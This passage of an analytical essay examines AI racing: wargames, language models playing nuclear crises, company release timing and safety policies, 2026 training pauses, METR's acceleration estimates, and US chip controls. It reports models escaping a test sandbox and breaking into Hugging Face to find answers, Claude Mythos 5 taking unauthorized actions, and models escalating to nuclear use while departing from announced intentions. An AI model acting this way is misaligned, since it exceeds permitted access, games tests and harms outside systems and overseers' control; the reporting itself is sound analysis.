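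In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Doing so would have removed a possible restraint on a frightened leader.

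RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to explore when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme, and how beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks. RAND describes the lessons from early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses", so they are not estimates of how likely an attack is.

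Players have also had to respond to sabotage. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which participants played US policymakers. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign escalated to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible and agree on a response in time. This fits Mueller's view that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage. It also suggests that a victim might not retaliate quickly, leaving more time to prevent a wider war.

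Few war games include a comparison group. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exception. In games held in early 2023, CSIS randomly varied how much AI a rival great power used across its national security agencies and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. The games were about the use of AI in government, however, not about a rival on the verge of AGI.

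An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that when people play a war game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why they made their decisions. By that standard, the most useful result from the RAND exercises is the link between belief in a first-mover advantage and support for aggressive action, rather than how any particular game ended.

### Language models in nuclear crises

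In early work, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used longer games and newer models, although developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved.

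Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
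| Claude Sonnet 4, median peak escalation | about 850 | about 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The deadline made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive, but the model did not always act early. Half of the games with a deadline ended well before it, and the other half ended within two turns of it. In one of the late endings, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn.

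Players in the duel and adoption models would have foreseen a last-minute attack and moved first, but GPT-5.2's opponents mostly did not. They predicted that it would stay restrained because it had been restrained so far. Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted that the strike would not come. People in the centipede game also stop later than backward reasoning implies, but they usually gain from waiting, whereas GPT-5.2's opponents lost.

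It is also unclear how much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior was due to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that no scenario was run both with and without one, so the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. They involved situations such as the possible fall of GPT-5.2's government or fear of a nuclear first strike, while the scenarios without deadlines involved alliance disputes and shifts in the balance of power. The situations in the deadline scenarios might have led GPT-5.2 to escalate even without a deadline. A better test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

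The wording of the prompts causes a similar problem. In every game about a shift in power, the models argued for acting before the balance changed. This is limited support for the theory of preventive war, because the prompts supplied a reason to act early. Claude explained that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which is little evidence of what it would conclude without that instruction. Payne had also described one of the leaders to the models as unpredictable, which may account for some of the erratic play.

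Some of the models' behaviour is clearly unlike that of governments. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, whereas no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. But only one model deliberately started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because random accidents, which Payne had included in the games, made its already extreme choices more extreme.

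Payne also summarises a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the crisis. According to the article in War on the Rocks, AI players can also invent facts and give unreliable answers very confidently. These are good reasons not to use models in place of human leaders when estimating the risk of war.

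The results matter more as a warning about AI advisers. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring how AI could assist people in a crisis. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to decisions about nuclear proliferation and arms control.

### What visibility and communication change

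Seeing a rival's actions can make people act sooner. In *Clock games* (2010), by Markus Brunnermeier and John Morgan, each player receives a signal at a random time and then decides how long to wait before moving. In theory, if players can see each other move, the first move makes everyone else follow immediately, and the experimental results were broadly consistent with this. Players also waited less when their signals arrived closer together. AI companies that learn of a breakthrough at about the same time might similarly wait less than companies that learn of it months apart.

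In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to a first-strike game and let only the player with more weapons attack. Deterrence was stronger when neither player could see how many weapons the other had, presumably because a player considering an attack couldn't be sure of having more. Peace also held better when the two players were evenly armed. Trade between them made attacks less likely but didn't necessarily stop them from spending money on weapons.

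This agrees with Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, and is another reason for evaluators at AI companies to report breaches but not progress. But secrecy worked in the experiment because players didn't know who was stronger. It might do less to reassure a government that already believed it was falling behind.

In the 2022 experiment by Abbink and colleagues, players started fewer preventive wars when they could communicate, even though nothing forced them to keep their word. Repeated play also reduced preventive wars. The commitment problem implies that such talk should have no effect between strictly self-interested players, but the participants may have disliked breaking promises, or expected others to dislike it. National leaders might feel less bound by a promise, especially if they could be out of office by the time they had to keep it.

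Communication was less calming between language models. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini in only half. Claude usually kept to its announcements when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in at least 60 percent of cases. When one side made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

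## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Outsiders see only part of what AI companies decide under competitive pressure. Companies publish their release dates and safety policies, but they rarely say how long they test a model or how much they spend on safety.

### Release dates

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat ChatGPT on major tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. In a memo described by Fortune (2025), he promised staff that within a week OpenAI would release a new reasoning model, which had done better than Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

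A reporter whose article appears on techyes had heard that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the date forward because of competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months and that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. These accounts are compatible, because Gemini 3 can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.2 but may have led it to launch a nearly finished model a week or two earlier.

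The code red also led OpenAI to postpone several other projects so it could put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, so OpenAI was catching up with a rival rather than preempting it. OpenAI also had investors to satisfy, and according to Fortune it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

#### Do releases cluster?

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models a market in which two companies' systems become better and safer with longer development, but the first company to release gets a larger market share. The paper predicts that major releases will cluster, and cites November 2025 as a striking confirmation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. The paper describes this as four models in six days,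 but the first and last releases were 12 days apart.

Whether that is more than a coincidence depends on how often companies release models. Suppose four companies each release models at random, averaging λ a day. Any of the four can start a cluster, and the other three must follow within *w* days, so the expected number of clusters a day is 4λ × (λ*w*)³. The table gives the result for a 12-day span.

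| Average time between one company's releases | Clusters expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 90 days | One every 26 years |
| 45 days | One every 20 months |
| 30 days | Three a year |

The November cluster therefore looks remarkable if a researcher counts only the most important models, but not if they also count minor updates. The choice of companies also matters. If six companies each release a model every 90 days, a cluster of any four would occur by chance about once every 21 months.

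In a fair test, a researcher would choose the companies and define a major release before looking at the dates. The researcher could then shift each company's calendar by a random number of weeks, keeping the gaps between its own releases, and count how many releases fall close to a rival's. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often chance produces as much clustering as the actual release dates do.

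Clustering that passed this test might still have another cause, since companies buy the same new chips, court the same business customers and want to finish before the same holidays. The dates are less informative than evidence that a company changed its plans after hearing about a rival's, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.2.

Qi's model may not predict clustered releases. In its main example, the first company releases at time 0.38, and the other's best release time is 2.40. A company that released at the same time as its rival would earn about 0.15, compared with 0.21 if it waited. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, too, one firm adopts early and the other much later. A tight cluster may therefore fit a different explanation, in which companies react to each other's launches to avoid losing attention or customers.

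Some of Qi's other predictions would make better tests. Qi predicts that a company that has made a large advance will keep developing it for longer, while one with a small advantage will hurry before the gap closes. Schedules should also speed up when a new competitor arrives. As evidence for this last prediction, Qi notes that OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and four months to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but those are only two intervals at one company, which was also growing quickly. A stronger test would compare many companies' schedules before and after a competitor entered, as DeepSeek did in January 2025.

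By late 2026, companies were releasing models so often that clusters of releases had become harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. But Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a company with such frequent releases will have some close to a rival's whether or not it intends to.

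### Testing time

Bringing a launch forward is most worrying if it shortens safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities sometimes had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When GPT-5.2 came out, Simo told reporters that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

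Automation could explain a real saving in testing time, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and an hour of such testing may find more than a week of manual work did in 2023. But newer models can also do more, which gives testers more to check, and people may need weeks to discover kinds of failure that no automated test covers yet. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of quality unless a company also reveals what it tested and whether testers had the final version of the model.

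Qi cites unnamed industry sources who said competitive pressure led companies to release models without holding them for long, and that managers overruled employees who asked for delays. These accounts are direct evidence that competitive pressure leads to earlier releases, but we can't tell from them how common the practice was.

In October 2024, Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In a review of the first year, described in its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The extension may well have improved the tests, so it does not prove that the company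 became less careful.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Safety policies show what a company expects to do under competitive pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

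Critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions prevent two companies that each promise to be more protective than the other from lowering each other's standards, since one would have to break its promise. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the clause still lets it partly lower its standards in response to a rival that makes no such promise.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI has under its clause, because no rival has to release anything dangerous first.

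Anthropic's wording has changed most. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that the company would temporarily pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless measures kept the risk acceptable. However, a footnote allowed the company to relax the safeguards if a rival had gone ahead without equivalent ones.

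In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

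The policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
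| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the situation in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause in that case. Yet the models of racing predict the strongest pressure in this situation, and an unconditional promise would have restrained the company most here.

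Qi calls the rewrite a direct confirmation that competition makes voluntary commitments collapse. The rewrite is good evidence that Anthropic expected competition to make its old promise too hard to keep. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and careless rivals did not, had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because of what rivals might do later, whereas OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival's release.

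### Pauses and restrictions in 2026

Within six months of the rewrite, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had deliberately made some of the tasks impossible. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the models found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

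OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many other projects could not continue until they met a stricter security standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said they would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

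Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic found the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

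These pauses contradict the strongest version of the racing argument, in which no company can slow down unless its rivals do. They also count against Tan's prediction that small disasters won't slow a race, at least over a few weeks. But conditions were unusually favourable for pausing, because the incidents embarrassed both companies at about the same time and neither had to stop everything. OpenAI continued to train and test at a smaller scale. Nolan thinks the companies were competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

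Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good start but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions. A pause that a company can start and end as it likes does little to reassure rivals, because they can't count on the company to pause again.

OpenAI also made release conditional on stronger safeguards. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the framework's clause about rivals may change.

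The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a lower test score for the sake of safety. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, a safeguard applied before release was especially valuable.

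The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking. The decision is evidence that a company in a close race will sacrifice some capability for safety, but it doesn't show that Moonshot would have accepted a lower score on coding or general reasoning, which matter more to its customers.

### Offers to slow down together

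In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each said that they would slow down if others did. Such an offer is easy to make, and the two developers in the worked example at the start could both make it sincerely and still strike if neither trusted the other enough. An offer is more useful when one company also takes a step that doesn't depend on the others, or gives them a way to check whether it has slowed down.

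The incidents of that summer made the idea more popular inside the companies. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

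In his essay of 12 September, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about a pause. He had thought one made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. By 2026, he believed researchers could learn a great deal from them. AI was also speeding up its own development, and he feared that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

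Amodei proposed three steps: admitting outside evaluators, setting common limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself unilaterally only to the first. The second would need agreement among the companies, and probably government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Das that he didn't believe the companies would stop improving their models, because of business pressure and the possibility that China would go ahead.

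In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in but argues that they are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. If so, competition creates the need for verification but also makes it less complete.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He also argues that competition can raise standards. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff and cost little. It's less likely to work for a long delay, during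 which a company could lose both revenue and the researchers who want to work on the best models.

#### Resignations

Some employees thought the companies were not doing enough. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's September essay. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

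By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Coxon and Robinson had seen decisions that outsiders could not, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. Their complaints also don't show how much of the haste came from rivals rather than from ambition or the need for revenue.

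### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

If AI systems do more of the AI research, companies may speed up even while their leaders ask everyone to slow down. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of automation, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. The company can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which has a more complicated definition.

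Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that the doubling is largely due to automated research, rather than to hiring more people or buying more chips, so that further acceleration is likely.

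Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, it would have to become 81 times as effective in that time, because the second year's gain multiplies the first. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity. Researchers also depend on computing power and on experiments that take time, so a company whose staff work twice as fast may not progress twice as fast.

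The words "or expect" let the company prepare before the data are conclusive. Measuring a rate of progress requires comparing several models, so an acceleration may be months old by the time the measurement is clear. The detection lag therefore also applies to the company's own rate of progress. However, an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and it leaves more to the company's judgement.

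#### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to internal data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and staff interviews. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

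The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index of test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, which left out its newest unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

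In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, finding that a staff survey did little to support the conclusions of Anthropic's February risk report.

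The measured acceleration could be too high. The index covers tasks that a computer can mark easily, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. However, METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies.

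#### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval is too imprecise to show whether the rate has doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably already been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

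The policy requires only the expectation, so the distinction doesn't change what Anthropic has to do, but it does affect how one judges the company's earlier statements. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration at the time. Declaring a threshold met before having proof is cautious, but the declaration came late if the speed-up was already visible in the company's private data.

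Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to strengthen security, monitor its AI development more closely and test its models for dangerous goals, but does not by itself require the company to slow down. Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor was about to reach the same point, but Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. It would also have to delay if every competitor near that point had strong safety measures and its own fell short of them. Neither commitment applies if some competitors are near that point and lack strong safety measures.

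Competition also limited what the public could learn. Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up could help other developers go faster, adding to the danger METR was worried about. The information was also commercially sensitive, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

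The acceleration strengthens the incentive to race. At double speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before, so being slightly behind is a greater disadvantage. A two-week pause gives up what used to be a month's work. A company that slowed down after crossing the threshold would therefore give up more than it would have a year earlier, when the danger was smaller.

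### Spending on safety

If competition weakens companies' safety efforts, the share of resources they devote to safety should fall as rivals get closer. No leading developer publishes a consistent figure that would show whether this happens.

The most precise recent number on the cost of safety work comes from *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in response to the breach adds about 20 percent to computing costs. Profile makes clear that this is 20 percent of the computing power used by the monitored models, not of the company's total. Monitoring would take 2 percent of OpenAI's total computing power if those models account for a tenth of it, and 10 percent if they account for half. The figure also leaves out salaries and all other safety work.

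In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible for that research. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Even a company that kept such a promise could use a shrinking share of its computing power for safety. If its total computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the original amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

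Nolan reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. This had a commercial cost, because those engineers would otherwise have been improving products. But better security also protects Anthropic's models from theft by competitors, so the company might have done much of this work even without any concern for public safety.

Any total for safety spending has the same problem of definition. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that wanted to look responsible could count all of that training as safety work. A useful measure would count only work done mainly to reduce risk, and would use the same definition every year. Embedded evaluators could check the figures without publishing the underlying budgets, and could see whether safety's share falls after a rival's successful launch, as it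 should if competition is reducing it.

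## What governments have done, and how real the race is

Analysts have proposed sabotage and missile strikes against a rival's AI programme, but there is no public evidence that the United States or China has tried either against the other. The main early action so far has been to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. These restrictions are preventive because they target what China might be able to do later, but they are far milder than an attack.

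### Chip controls as early action

Before 2022, the US government mainly blocked exports that were likely to have military uses or to threaten its technological lead, as CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains. It was content with a modest lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). That aim has no obvious stopping point, which may be why Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough.

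Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS justified this on military grounds, calling the chips "critical for military advantage". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the US government also wanted to slow China's development of competing AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports a further motive, the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Officials worried more about this after ChatGPT came out that November, so the worry may explain later revisions to the controls better than the original version.

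Acting early meant that the US government imposed chip export controls without its allies. It afterwards negotiated matching restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands, which also make chip equipment. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) discusses whether the government should have spent more time getting allies on board.

The controls have changed almost every year since, sometimes becoming tighter and sometimes looser. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's report, its later *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

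| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | Adds chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the limits |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, and 140 companies and other bodies |
| January 2025 | Proposes licences for advanced chips in most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule) |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
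| August 2025 | Approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Opens the way to sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25 percent tariff |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres |

Companies worked around each limit. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 chip, Nvidia sold China a version called the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used a similar chip, the H800, for its language model. A year later BIS restricted the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20.

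Controls can also lead companies to buy earlier. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to write its rules and may reveal what is coming, which gives Chinese companies a chance to stockpile. A company that expects a ban in six months has a reason to buy several years' supply now.

A government may hurry for reasons unrelated to its rival. The Biden administration announced the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office, and its deadline was the arrival of a new president rather than an advance by China. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the head of a trade group accused the administration of "rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion".

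The November 2026 rule closes a large gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in third countries when they could not buy them. The supplier or data centre now needs a licence if the company will have access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. It also covers computing power used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

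### Whether the controls slowed China

US sales of chip-making equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fall began around the time of the export controls, but the figures leave out sales through other countries. They also don't show how many advanced chips China made or what its AI developers could do with them.

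China's own requests are stronger evidence that the export controls hurt it. It has reportedly pressed the United States to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which some experts consider the main obstacle to making advanced AI chips in China. It would be unlikely to use its bargaining power on this if the controls did no harm.

The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether export controls have worked, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese developers have also had several ways to reduce the controls' effect, including modified Nvidia chips, rented computing power and distillation.

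The most common objection is that the controls help China's chip industry. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes a 2022 version of this argument. Chinese chip designers couldn't win customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and they couldn't improve their chips without the revenue and experience that customers would bring. By keeping Nvidia out, the United States would send them those customers.

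But China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. A 2014 national policy set the goal of leading the world in every part of chip production by 2030. Chinese officials also discouraged some purchases after the US began to loosen the controls. In 2025 they raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. This may have been a push for self-reliance, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that China may also have been holding out for better chips.

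Nvidia had sold no H200s to China two months after Trump decided to allow it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The cause could be Chinese reluctance or American conditions, which required laboratory testing for each chip model and a licence for each sale.

The controls could slow China at first and speed it up later. Suppose a country imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10 itself, with domestic output growing by 20 percent a year. Controls cut its imports to 40, but domestic chip makers gain customers, so their output grows by 60 percent a year. At first the country gets 50 units a year instead of 110. After four years it still gets less than it would have without the controls (106 units against 121), but after five it gets more (145 against 125).

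Support for the controls therefore depends partly on when people expect the decisive years to come. Someone who expects AGI within three years would accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 in return for a larger lead now, but someone who expects the contest to last decades would not.

#### Controls as something to trade

A government can reverse an export control, unlike an attack, and the US government has used that reversibility to bargain. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China paused new restrictions on rare earths for a year and the United States paused the expansion of its export control list, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

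These deals fit poorly with the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. A government that believed this would be unlikely to sell its rival Nvidia's second-best AI chip in return for a 25 percent tariff. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips are less likely to build a rival industry. Washington also appears divided. BIS attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement.

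### The attacks on Gulf data centres

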